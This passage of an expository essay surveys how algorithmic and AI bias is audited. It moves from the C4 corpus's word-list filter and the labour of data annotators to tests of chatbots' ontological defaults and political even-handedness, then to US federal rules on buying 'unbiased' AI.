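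Technical researchers have also responded to the criticism by widening what they measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of ordinary audits. One is that they treat a measured gap as exact, even in a group so small that the gap could be chance. Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to group size and identifies when there is too little data for a verdict.

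The other weakness of ordinary audits is that they look at people one at a time. A navigation app that finds the best routes for traffic overall may steer customers away from the shops in one neighbourhood, and comparing individual predictions would not reveal this. Ferrara's work on networks measures such effects. It also includes a test for models that produce equal results for different groups but treat them differently along the way, for example by favouring women on one feature and penalizing them on another. A second model predicts each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decision. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. These methods address part of the framing trap, but the people who use them still have to decide whether the system should exist.

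### Whether small repairs delay larger ones

Some critics make the stronger charge that fairness work protects the practices it is meant to improve. Green argues that when courts adopt a risk tool, jailing high-risk defendants comes to look like the proper response to risk, which hinders efforts to find alternatives. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) contend that the pursuit of fairness keeps failing, and want to replace it with "algorithmic reparation", which is built on repair and redress. Narayanan calls work on the bias of hiring tools "a bandage for a bandage". He thinks employers buy the tools to avoid admitting that their hiring doesn't work, and that fixing the bias then draws attention away from the tools' own failings. But he is not sure that this does harm. It may just do no good, and he says the claim that small improvements forestall deeper reform is hard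 to test.

Nobody can observe when the reform would have come without the repair. Comparing counties that bought risk tools with counties that did not would not settle the question, because a county that bought one may already have been more willing than others to change its bail system, or may have bought it to avoid other changes.

Narayanan's best evidence comes from hiring, where vendors gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding any scrutiny of validity. This shows that companies can use fairness work to protect a product, but not that anyone would have forced them to prove validity without bias audits. In contrast, ProPublica's test of COMPAS, which was a bias audit, made pretrial risk tools a public controversy. Green lists this test among the evaluations that could help justify structural reform, and notes that statistics on police stop-and-frisk searches have supported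 campaigns to restrict or abolish the practice.

The effect of a repair may therefore depend on who controls the audit results. A vendor that commissions its own audit can advertise that it passed without mentioning what the audit left out. A journalist or campaigner who publishes a disparity doesn't have the vendor's incentive to avoid looking further.

A repair that delays deeper reform may still be worth making. Suppose the repair would spare 100 people a year from unjustified detention, and the reform would spare 1,000. If the reform would otherwise arrive in nine years and the repair delays it by one, the repair spares 1,000 people over ten years, the same number the reform would have spared in the tenth year. In this example, the repair does more good than harm only if the delay is shorter than a year. If the reform was never going to happen, the repair delays nothing. Critics who would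 withhold a repair because it might delay reform need some estimate of the delay, since the 100 people a year would be in jail in the meantime.

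## Auditing datasets through their history, labour and classifications

Hanna and colleagues asked a journalist who had used a Florida sheriff's office's records how the office had assigned a race to each defendant, and the journalist could not tell them. A bias audit can compare error rates between the groups in such records without anyone knowing how people were assigned to them. To recover this history, researchers who want to audit the assumptions themselves have proposed reading a dataset's documents, interviewing the people who built it, and examining what its builders discarded. A filter that removed pages from a large collection of web text is a good case for judging these methods.

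### The word list in C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, holds 365 million English web pages for training language models. Raffel and colleagues built it from one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by removing text that did not look like natural English. They also dropped every page containing any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". This rule was an attempt to prevent harm by keeping offensive language out.

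Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. By their counts, the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the lost pages were unusually long. The rule makes this likely. If each word on a page has a small chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability

P(kept) = (1 − q)ⁿ

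If q is one in 10,000, a 400-word page survives 96% of the time and a 10,000-word page only 37% of the time.

The researchers used a clustering program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. To see which people the lost pages were about, the researchers took words for identities and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and removal:

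PMI = log [P(word and removed) / (P(word) × P(removed))]

The score is zero if a page's removal is unrelated to the word. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The filter caught sexual material, as its makers intended, but most of the removed pages fell into groups on other topics, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

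They then estimated the dialect of each page with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and American census data.

| Most likely dialect | Pages the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The gap in removal rates is very large, but the last column needs another explanation. If African American English's remaining share of 0.07% reflects a loss of 42%, it would have made up only about 0.11% of the pages without the list. Most of its scarcity must come from the crawl, the other filters, or a dialect program that was trained on tweets and may not recognize the dialect on ordinary web pages. That program also relies on census categories of race, which an audit of assumptions would have to question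 too.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. More sophisticated filters also involve choices. A 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, cited in *The Power of Absence* (Sherman, Morisson and colleagues, 2024), found that filters that select "high quality" pages favoured language associated with wealthier, more educated and more urban American postcodes.

### What a datasheet records

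Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, the best-known tool for documenting a dataset. In it, the makers describe why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. Part of its stated aim is to encourage makers to reflect on "any underlying assumptions" (quoted in Ciston, 2025, *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*).

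Raffel and colleagues had published their filters and the word list was public, so a datasheet for C4 could have described the list accurately in one sentence. That sentence would not have included the 42% figure, which had to be found by comparison with the discarded pages. Dodge and colleagues therefore want the documentation of web text to cover what its makers excluded, as well as the included text and the sites it came from. The largest source in C4 was Google's collection of patents. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require another language, so much of their English may be machine translation. About half of the pages were on servers in the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

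Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, criticize a datasheet question about whether a dataset identifies any subpopulations, such as races. A dataset's maker can answer by listing five races. Readers then learn which categories the dataset uses, but not where they came from or how annotators assigned people to them, and the list may make the categories look natural. This is partly a criticism of lazy answers, which are not what the datasheet's designers hoped for, but even careful makers cannot record assumptions they haven't noticed.

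Many dataset makers document much less than they know. Ciston warns that some datasets have no datasheet and that many datasheets are incomplete. Miceli and colleagues attribute this partly to the companies that commission data, which often treat the relevant information as a corporate secret and documentation as an optional expense.

### Tracing how a dataset became normal

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme called a genealogy of machine-learning data. They took the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who traced how practices that people take for granted formed and changed. They think of datasets as infrastructure. Once a dataset works well enough, researchers stop noticing it and forget that somebody made debatable decisions about it. They also compare standard datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists study because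 it is easy to obtain and handle. Researchers who rely on one convenient dataset can lose sight of the harder problem it stands for.

Their programme has four questions, each with its own kind of evidence. The last column of the table applies them to C4.

| Question | What the auditor collects | For C4 |
|---|---|---|
| How do the makers describe and justify their decisions? | The dataset, its papers and its documentation | What reason did they give for the word list? |
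| What is its history, and what circumstances shaped it? | Interviews with the makers and others who worked on it, and historical records | Who wrote the list, and for what purpose? |
| How did it become a standard, and how did that affect research? | Citation patterns and links between institutions | Which developers adopted it, and what did they use before? |
| How do people in the field handle data now? | Long observation inside laboratories | Do teams read any of what their filters remove? |

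Dodge and colleagues report that the blocklist used to filter C4 began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words while people typed. Blocking too many words does little harm in a search engine, because users can finish typing the word themselves. In C4, the list removes every page that contains a listed word. This is an example of the portability trap, and an auditor could not discover it from the performance of a model trained on C4.

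Interviews and records also protect auditors from mistakes like the one Crawford and Paglen made when they misdescribed what JAFFE's makers believed. A genealogy produces a history of decisions that people could have made differently. Denton and colleagues want that history to help outsiders contest a dataset, since they think transparency achieves little if nobody can change what it reveals. Some of them later applied the method to ImageNet and, according to Sherman and colleagues, found that large image datasets rest on assumptions about accumulating data and on hiding some of the work involved.

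### Who writes the annotators' instructions

Miceli and colleagues want researchers to study power in data work instead of bias. They begin with a 2015 case in which Facebook's software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America as false and cancelled their accounts. Miceli and colleagues do not think it would be wrong for engineers to add more Indigenous names to the training data, but this would not settle who decides what counts as a real name, or whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

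Miceli and colleagues make a similar argument about the people who label data. Many researchers treat these workers' opinions as a source of bias and design methods to limit their influence. Miceli and colleagues reply that the workers usually have little room to apply their own opinions. Managers and clients set the categories and write the instructions, and a worker who ignores the instructions risks a ban from the platform.

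Interviews from the researchers' continuing study in Latin America show why few workers would take that risk. Most of the Argentine workers they interviewed lived in poor areas around Buenos Aires and earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. Melba, a retired Venezuelan, had a monthly pension worth one dollar, which she said would not buy half a dozen eggs. Juan, also Venezuelan, could have earned about as much harvesting crops in Colombia, but labelling data let him stay with his family. Ciston describes related research in which Miceli and Posada found that most classification tasks for such workers were either-or choices. Clients encouraged the workers to ignore ambiguity.

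A common check on labels, which tests whether individual workers are biased, would miss this influence. Suppose a client tells ten workers to mark a post as offensive whenever it contains a word on a list. If they all follow the rule, they agree on every post and the test finds no bias, but the labels still reflect the client's view that it doesn't matter who is speaking or why.

An auditor who follows Miceli and colleagues observes and interviews the people on both sides of the contract. The questions include who the workers are, what the client wants, what pressures the client is under, and how the workers' conditions affect the data. The findings show who could decide what, and may lead to a different repair, such as rewriting the instructions or treating workers' disagreement as a sign of a fault in the task. DAIR, a research institute critical of large-scale data collection, similarly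 treats data workers as knowledgeable builders of AI systems in its *Documentation & accountability* project.

The interviews are good evidence that these workers cannot dispute their instructions. They do not show how many of a particular dataset's errors come from the instructions rather than from the workers' own judgement, which may have more influence when the instructions are vague. Having the same workers label the same posts under two sets of instructions would help to separate these sources of error.

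### Choosing a world-view on purpose

In *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) draw on feminist theory and critical race studies to argue that if every dataset about people reflects somebody's view of the world, a curator could choose that view deliberately. They accept that rebalancing or relabelling data reduces bias in narrow settings. But rebalancing can mean gathering more data about people whom governments and companies already watch closely, and it leaves the ideas of gender and race in the data unexamined. They prefer to select data that represent those ideas as an AI system ought to learn them.

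*Ethical data curation for AI* (Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan, 2021) then sets out four principles for curators. The first is to address the social construction of knowledge, which for C4 would mean asking whose idea of offensive language the list expresses. The second is to include "subjugated" and new forms of knowledge, so C4's curators would look for writing that the usual sources leave out or treat as inferior, including African American English. The third is to support critical evaluation of the theoretical concepts in the data. This would cover the concept of a "bad word", which is doubtful because, as Dodge and colleagues note, people find a reclaimed slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. The fourth is to recognize that knowledge is reflexive, which would apply to the curators themselves, since their own experience affects which pages strike them as normal.

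The difficulty is who chooses. A curator who disapproves of homosexuality could use the same reasoning to justify removing every page about same-sex relationships. Leavy and colleagues want the people most exposed to discrimination to take part, and they take their standards from theories of justice that other people reject. Their approach is therefore a moral position that won't persuade someone who doesn't share it. Its advantage over the word list is that curators have to state their position, so others can argue with it.

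When an auditor cannot reach the people concerned, *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) recommends a "data biography", a record of who owns the data and who collected it, where, when, why and how.

### Questions for people who reuse data

Ciston's guide is for people who work with datasets they did not make, as most dataset users do. It divides its questions into three stages. The first is the dataset's origins: who paid for it, how annotators labelled it, whether the original instructions survive, who is missing, and whether the people in it consented. The second is the new use, including how far it departs from the original purpose and what the user assumes while cleaning the data. A cell may be blank, for example, because nobody ever collected the value. The third is stewardship, which covers who will maintain the dataset, correct it and eventually withdraw it. People often keep using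 a dataset after it has been withdrawn. Ciston cites research by Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, who traced six popular datasets that stayed in use.

Each answer may lead the user to document a limitation, consult the people affected, look for another dataset, or stop. Ciston repeatedly includes the option "just don't build it", and suggests that explaining why a team abandoned a dataset can be a useful contribution. Someone considering C4 for a medical chatbot would learn at the first stage that the word-list filter had removed pages about health, and could use the version without that filter or add medical text from elsewhere.

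Hermeneutic reverse engineering goes further, because the auditor also designs an alternative. Anne Balsamo described the method in her 2011 book *Designing Culture*, and *Investigating AI systems* (2025) applies it to AI. Reverse engineering means taking a device apart to see how it works, and hermeneutics is the study of interpretation. The method examines how a technology's parts give it meaning, and what else it could mean. The auditor observes and describes the technology, analyses and interprets it, then articulates its meaning and rearticulates it in a different form. The auditor then makes a prototype, assesses and revises it in repeated rounds, produces a final version, and reflects on and criticizes the result.

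C4 can illustrate most of the steps in *Investigating AI systems*, which does not work through a case itself. An auditor would first describe the rule, that one listed word removes a page, and then analyse its parts, the list and the penalty. Next, the auditor would interpret the rule to identify its assumption that a word is offensive whoever uses it. To articulate that assumption, the auditor would connect it to its setting, such as the search engine where the list began. To rearticulate it, the auditor would imagine a filter based on different assumptions, perhaps designed with speakers of the affected dialects. The auditor would prototype that filter, compare what it keeps and removes with the original, and revise it. Once the new filter was usable, the auditor would criticize it as well.

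The auditor's questions include whose stories a dataset contains, what counts as normal in the system, and what the system would look like if marginalized people had designed it. The steps are loosely defined, so two auditors could easily disagree about where interpretation ends and articulation begins. Still, making a prototype forces a critic to face the problem the original makers had. For example, anyone who replaces the C4 list must decide what to do with the sexual pages it did catch.

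### Slow work, and readers who disagree

At a minute a page, one person would need about 3,000 working years to read C4. Auditors can sample instead, as Dodge and colleagues did, but with a sample of 50 pages, an estimate near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Archivists and librarians have faced the same problem for longer. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) describes efforts to review old catalogue entries for biased language, which staff still do largely by hand. The Library of Congress alone adds about 10,000 items a day. Havens and colleagues trained models to flag gender-biased language in a Scottish archive's catalogue, then held a workshop where professionals assessed the results. The models helped participants notice kinds of bias in their collections that they had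 not considered, but could not find bias comprehensively or reliably because it depends so much on context.

People also disagree about whether an entry is biased. One entry in the catalogue says that a doctor, Susan Binnie Anderson, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going" as a young married woman with two small children. One reader may see an assumption that mothers cannot have careers, while another may see a description of what happened to her. Havens and colleagues point out that the entry mentions neither the social pressures of the time nor whether her husband had the same difficulty. More careful reading will not settle a case like this, but recording the disagreement would tell later users that the entry is open to dispute.

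These methods also rarely lead to a firm conclusion. An auditor can calculate whether a hiring screen meets the 80% guideline, but there is no numerical threshold for when a dataset's history becomes unacceptable. The C4 study did reach a firm recommendation, by combining measurement with historical research. The removal rates showed a problem, and the list's origin in a search engine helps explain it.

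Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Dodge and colleagues could study C4 because its makers had published enough to recreate it, but the makers of similar datasets, including the one behind GPT-3, did not release them. *Investigating AI systems* concedes that proprietary systems allow only a partial analysis, and suggests working backwards from their outputs. That can reveal a problem, but often not its cause. If a chatbot writes African American English badly, an outsider who sees only its answers cannot tell whether the cause is a word list, too little of the dialect in the original crawl, or later training.

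### Critics inside the team

In *Critique and Contribute* (2017), Neff, Tanweer and colleagues argued that critics should help improve data science as well as criticize it. Two of them had spent more than two years observing academic data scientists while working in the same organization, and the other two had studied engineers who model the energy use of buildings. They found that data scientists often worried about issues that scholars in critical data studies accuse them of ignoring, such as the context of their data and the judgements built into it.

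One team had records from a transit agency's prepaid cards and wanted to know whether different communities received equal service. It realized that the records covered only people who paid by card, and that poorer passengers might be more likely to pay cash. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 passengers, and 900 use cards in the richer district but only 400 do in the poorer one. A planner who relied on the records alone would think the richer district had more than twice as many passengers. One of the researchers described the task as "making the data less terrible", which included finding out who was missing from it.

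Neff and colleagues therefore recommend that social scientists and humanities scholars work within data science projects, and that organizations change how they work so that doubts like the transit team's reach more of the people involved. They argue that individual conscience is not enough because well-meaning data scientists often have no influence over the wider consequences of their work. Much of their evidence comes from universities and "data for good" projects, which probably attract unusually reflective people. A company that sells hiring software may be less willing to let a sociologist delay a release.

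Dodge and colleagues also combined criticism with practical help. They published C4 with and without the word-list filter, which saved other researchers the thousands of dollars it cost to recreate the dataset, and they opened a public forum for reporting further problems.

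## Auditing the worldview of a language model

An auditor can compare the retailer's hiring screen with the 80% guideline because the screen makes decisions that can be counted. A chatbot that answers "What is a tree?" makes no such decision. A botanist might talk about the fungi that trade minerals with the roots, a nutritionist about the starch in the roots, and a spiritual healer about trees whispering to one another. Nobody has established which of these answers is unbiased, so the auditor has no baseline to compare the others with. A model will still give some answer by default, and a great many people will read it.

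In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out that bias is always relative to some standard, and that no such standard exists for much of what people ask a chatbot. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to examine a model's assumptions without first agreeing on the right answer.

### Fourteen questions and a tree without roots

Ontology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) argue that research on bias mostly examines values, such as whether a model is fair to a group, and neglects what a model assumes to exist. When they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew a symmetrical crown on an isolated trunk. When they added that they were from Iran, the style changed, but the tree still had no visible roots. An auditor looking only at values might object to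 the caricature of Iran without asking why the roots are missing, which is a question about ontology.

Haghighi and colleagues also put 14 questions to four chatbots of the time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard.

| Questions | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What an ontology is | GPT-3.5 gave the meaning from computer science, and the others began with philosophy |
| 2–6 | The ontology behind the chatbot, its beliefs, its training text and its answers | Copilot mostly declined. Bard answered that it strives for neutrality but "inevitably" has a stance |
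| 7–9 | The views a person would form after memorizing all the training text | No chatbot named a non-Western philosophy until question 9 asked for one |
| 10 | Whether the chatbot can say in which ontology an answer is valid | Three said they could. GPT-4 warned that such assumptions are often implicit |
| 11–12 | What a human is | All four described a biological individual |
| 13–14 | Where that definition is valid, and which ontologies reject it | Copilot and GPT-3.5 mentioned Indigenous views. Bard and GPT-4 needed a further prompt |

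The answers about humans are the most informative. A person could also be seen as a symbiotic being that depends on gut microbes, or as someone who exists only through ties to others. Bard described humans as interconnected once the researchers told it to consider non-Western ontologies. The model could therefore produce this idea but did not do so by default, and Haghighi and colleagues conclude that more varied training data may not be enough to change the defaults. They also found that the chatbots listed Western schools such as rationalism by name but often grouped others as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies".

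This is weak evidence about chatbots in general. The researchers asked each chatbot each question once and do not present the study as a systematic audit, and all four systems are now old. "A biological individual" is also a sensible reply to a short question from a stranger. The default matters more in an application such as therapy, where a chatbot that treats healing as a private matter may never suggest involving family or community.

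Another weakness of questions 2 to 6 is that they ask a model to describe itself. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5's self-descriptions in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*. When they asked which general categories it used to organize its knowledge, it listed categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used in its other answers. In one session, it described national flags as having both physical and abstract characteristics, and later described a flag as physical and not abstract.

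Köhler and Neuhaus got better results by asking indirectly, much as tests of implicit bias do. When asked for the difference between a monkey and a hammer, ChatGPT answered that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object, although the question hadn't mentioned categories. Köhler and Neuhaus varied such questions and kept only the categories that recurred. By that standard, the picture of the tree and the answer to "What is a human?" are better evidence than anything Bard wrote about its own neutrality.

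### A simulated person's memory

Assumptions about people can also enter through the software that developers build around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a 2023 program in which 25 characters live in a simulated town. A language model writes what each character does from a one-paragraph description of the character and a store of memories. Because the developers published their code, the researchers could read the assumptions directly in it.

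The program chooses which memories to show the model by their relevance, recency and importance. The model rates importance, and the developers' paper gives a breakup as an example of a high score and breakfast as a low one. Suppose the program adds the three scores, each between 0 and 1. This morning's breakfast gets 0.5 for relevance, 0.9 for recency and 0.1 for importance, a total of 1.5. Last month's breakup gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, a total of 1.7, so the character remembers the breakup. Someone who eats breakfast with a dying parent should remember the breakfast instead, but the character will do so only if its description or the model's rating allows for it. Dreams get no score because the program records only waking events, though many cultures treat dreams as important.

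Other design choices are just as specific. Characters plan their day in blocks of five hours, then one hour, then 5 to 15 minutes. A user can set fire to a character's stove, but the fire will never change the character's description, though it might change a real person. In the developers' test of believability, the full program got higher ratings than crowdworkers playing the same characters. This result leads Haghighi and colleagues to doubt the test, since it may have penalized the mistakes and memory lapses of real people.

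Any simulation has to leave things out, and leaving out the villagers' dreams does little harm to a game. The criticism is stronger when researchers present such agents as stand-ins for people, or when other developers copy the design until its model of memory seems like the only one.

Haghighi and colleagues draw four questions from their analysis for designers to ask at every stage. Does the system allow for more than one way of understanding reality? Does it describe a specific way of life or an abstract category such as "Indigenous"? Can its assumptions change over time? Does it do what its makers intended? For example, when human raters choose between two answers during training, they cannot introduce a view that neither answer contains. One alternative is a small model with a known origin, such as N'TOO, which the artist Stephanie Dinkins trained on oral histories from her family. Haghighi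 and colleagues admit that simply telling a model to be more diverse tends to produce stereotypes, and they have not tested whether their questions lead to better systems.

### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

Murray-Rust and colleagues start from feminist philosophy of science. In 1988, Donna Haraway criticized what she called the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Her alternative, situated knowledge, holds that people always know things from a particular place, with particular instruments and interests. She argued that others can hold someone to account for a claim only if they know where it was made from, but she did not conclude that all claims are equally good.

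Sandra Harding made a related argument in 1991. Scientists usually protect objectivity by keeping individual researchers' preferences out of the result, which she considered a weak form of objectivity. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, their results will agree and nobody will notice the assumption, just as ten annotators who follow the same flawed instruction will agree on every label. Harding's "strong objectivity" also requires researchers to examine their shared beliefs, including their own relation to what they study.

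Social scientists apply these ideas in positionality statements, in which researchers describe their position relative to their subject. Murray-Rust and colleagues extend the practice to language models. A model has no life to describe, so they divide it into layers and ask who made each layer, what its makers intended, and what it does. The table is a shortened version of their matrix.

| Layer | Makers | Intended behaviour | Actual behaviour |
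|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Countless writers, mostly unaware of the model | Each writer's own purpose and audience | Effects the writers did not intend |
| Training corpus | People who choose sources and filters | Rules for what to include | Political leanings, missing dialects |
| Further training | Raters and safety teams | Written specifications of good behaviour | Flattery, trade-offs between values |
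| System prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation | Product teams and business customers | An identity, values and a style | Older tendencies that persist under the new identity |
| Application | Interface designers, suppliers of search tools | Cues about how far to trust the answer | Users who rely on confident wording |
| Conversation | The user | A requested role or opinion | Drift, persuasion, role-play |

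Anthropic's work on its chatbot Claude can fill in the row on further training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards the model in training for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait gives the intended behaviour, which is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. To test the actual behaviour, the company gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. By its measure, the model was even-handed 94% of the time. It acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its answers and refused 3% of requests.

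The column for makers is nearly empty because the post does not describe the people who wrote the traits or their politics. This fits a pattern Murray-Rust and colleagues found across the matrix, where statements about makers mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators, and rarely the companies. The 94% in the third column reflects both the training and the system prompt, because Anthropic ran its test with a prompt that also asks for even-handedness. To measure the effect of training alone, an auditor would have to repeat the test without the prompt.

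### Whether a model can have a position

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that it is useful to ask what position a chatbot's text comes from, because people treat the text as if somebody were speaking and often believe it more than they should. Giving software a position sounds odd, since it has no body, class, childhood or stake in the outcome, and they agree that models are not people and cannot answer for what they write. They also acknowledge the worry that they are applying a concept built by and for marginalized people to corporate products. They reply that philosophers developed the concept to explain why some people get too little credibility, and that it can equally explain why a chatbot gets too much.

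The reply works as long as the inquiry leads back to people. "The model's position" can be shorthand for choices by writers, engineers, raters and customers, each of whom could have chosen differently. Careless use of the phrase would shift responsibility for a company's decisions onto its software. The phrase also suggests that a model's behaviour is more stable than it is. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire.

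W. Russell Neuman proposes the opposite view, that a language model can offer a "view from everywhere" because it has absorbed so many identities without living any of them. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the texts come from one corpus, raters filter the answers, and a company writes the specification, so the result is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Some makers do say where their models' views come from. Te Hiku Media built its Māori language models on a corpus that the community governs, and the makers of GPT-NL present its training data as having a European viewpoint.

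### Changing only the name

A model's worldview can also have measurable effects. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested whether models judge the same sentence differently when it names a different politician, country or company. In one test sentence, X circulates an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners try to verify them. The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

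The researchers used 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories, with four tasks for each type and about 1,000 sentences per task. They ran these through 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four styles of prompt, and collected 1.9 billion data points. Because GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, they compared the results with those from real news articles, tweets and financial texts. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the two sets of results ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

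To score a name e in a sentence t, they gave each label a weight w, positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones, and averaged the weights using the model's probabilities:

s(e, t) = sum over labels of w × P(label | t, e)

They then compared the result with the average for all the names in the same sentence:

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − average of s) / standard deviation of s

Averaging δ over sentences and tasks gives the name's final score. These are some of the results:

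| | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, by politics | Left, centre-left and centre: 0.040 | Right and far right: −0.052 |
| Politicians, by gender | Women: 0.075 | Men: −0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialized: 0.277 | Global South: −0.053 |
| Companies, by region | Western: 0.045 | Global South: −0.023 |
| Companies, by industry | Retail: 0.054 | Pharmaceuticals, property and defence: −0.044 |

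Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern scored 0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87; among countries, Sweden scored 0.62 and North Korea −1.26; and among companies, Google scored 0.82 and Venezuela's state oil company −0.59. Some tasks reversed the average pattern. Far-right politicians scored slightly above the rest on leadership, and Israel averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the task was to detect breaches of international law. Prompts in Chinese or Russian produced smaller differences between names but the same general pattern. Effects were stronger in larger models and weaker in models further trained to follow instructions.

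### The baseline in the name test

This audit's standard is that the company's name should make no difference. That is reasonable when the sentence already settles the answer. A tool that raises the risk rating on a clean earnings report because of the company's name has clearly made a mistake. But the standard would not suit every task. The Japanese utility TEPCO scored −0.28, possibly because of the Fukushima disaster. An analyst should ignore the disaster when classifying a single sentence but consider it when assessing the company's long-term risk.

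The scores have a second baseline, the average name on the list. Suppose a model gives "not credible" a probability of 96% for Sweden and 98% for Algeria. With weights of 1 and −1, the values of s are −0.92 and −0.96. If these are the only two names, the average is −0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so Sweden scores 1 and Algeria −1, even though the model chose the correct label both times. A score therefore shows how a model rates a name relative to the others, but not how often the name leads to a wrong answer. A model that rated every country too low by the same amount would score zero for all of them.

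The weights also contain judgements. Far-right politicians scored low on the policy task partly because models linked them to labels such as "populism", so that label seems to have counted as undesirable, which a populist voter could dispute. Elbouanani and colleagues caution that the differences may reflect associations or knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. They tested only classification, and no closed models, so the results do not show how a commercial chatbot would write about any of these names.

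### Companies' definitions of political neutrality

AI companies need some standard for political answers, and they have published different ones. Anthropic defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Its test covers 150 topics with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. A pair scores badly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

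Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of answers and was also one of the models tested. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. This shows that the graders were consistent with each other, but two models could share a blind spot. They also interpreted the standard differently in places. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4.

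OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses objectivity as the standard and scores each answer separately. It lists five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. The test has about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. Even the reference answers its staff wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

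Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards can rate the same chatbot differently. If a chatbot eagerly agreed with both conservatives and liberals, its paired answers could match in depth and quality and score well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader would mark both down for amplifying the user's view. Anthropic's separate count of opposing perspectives would catch some of this. Both companies concentrated on American politics, and Anthropic states that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

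### The American government's definition

A third standard comes from Executive Order 14319, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to exclude, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. Anthropic published its test that November, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

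The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on 11 December 2025. According to Government Executive (2025), the memo requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules. Companies seeking contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

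Agencies are now applying the order to contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers that they must enforce the "unbiased AI principles". In August, technology companies objected to several parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, including those principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued its AI purchasing policy on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with an effective date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon followed with guidance to its own buyers that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

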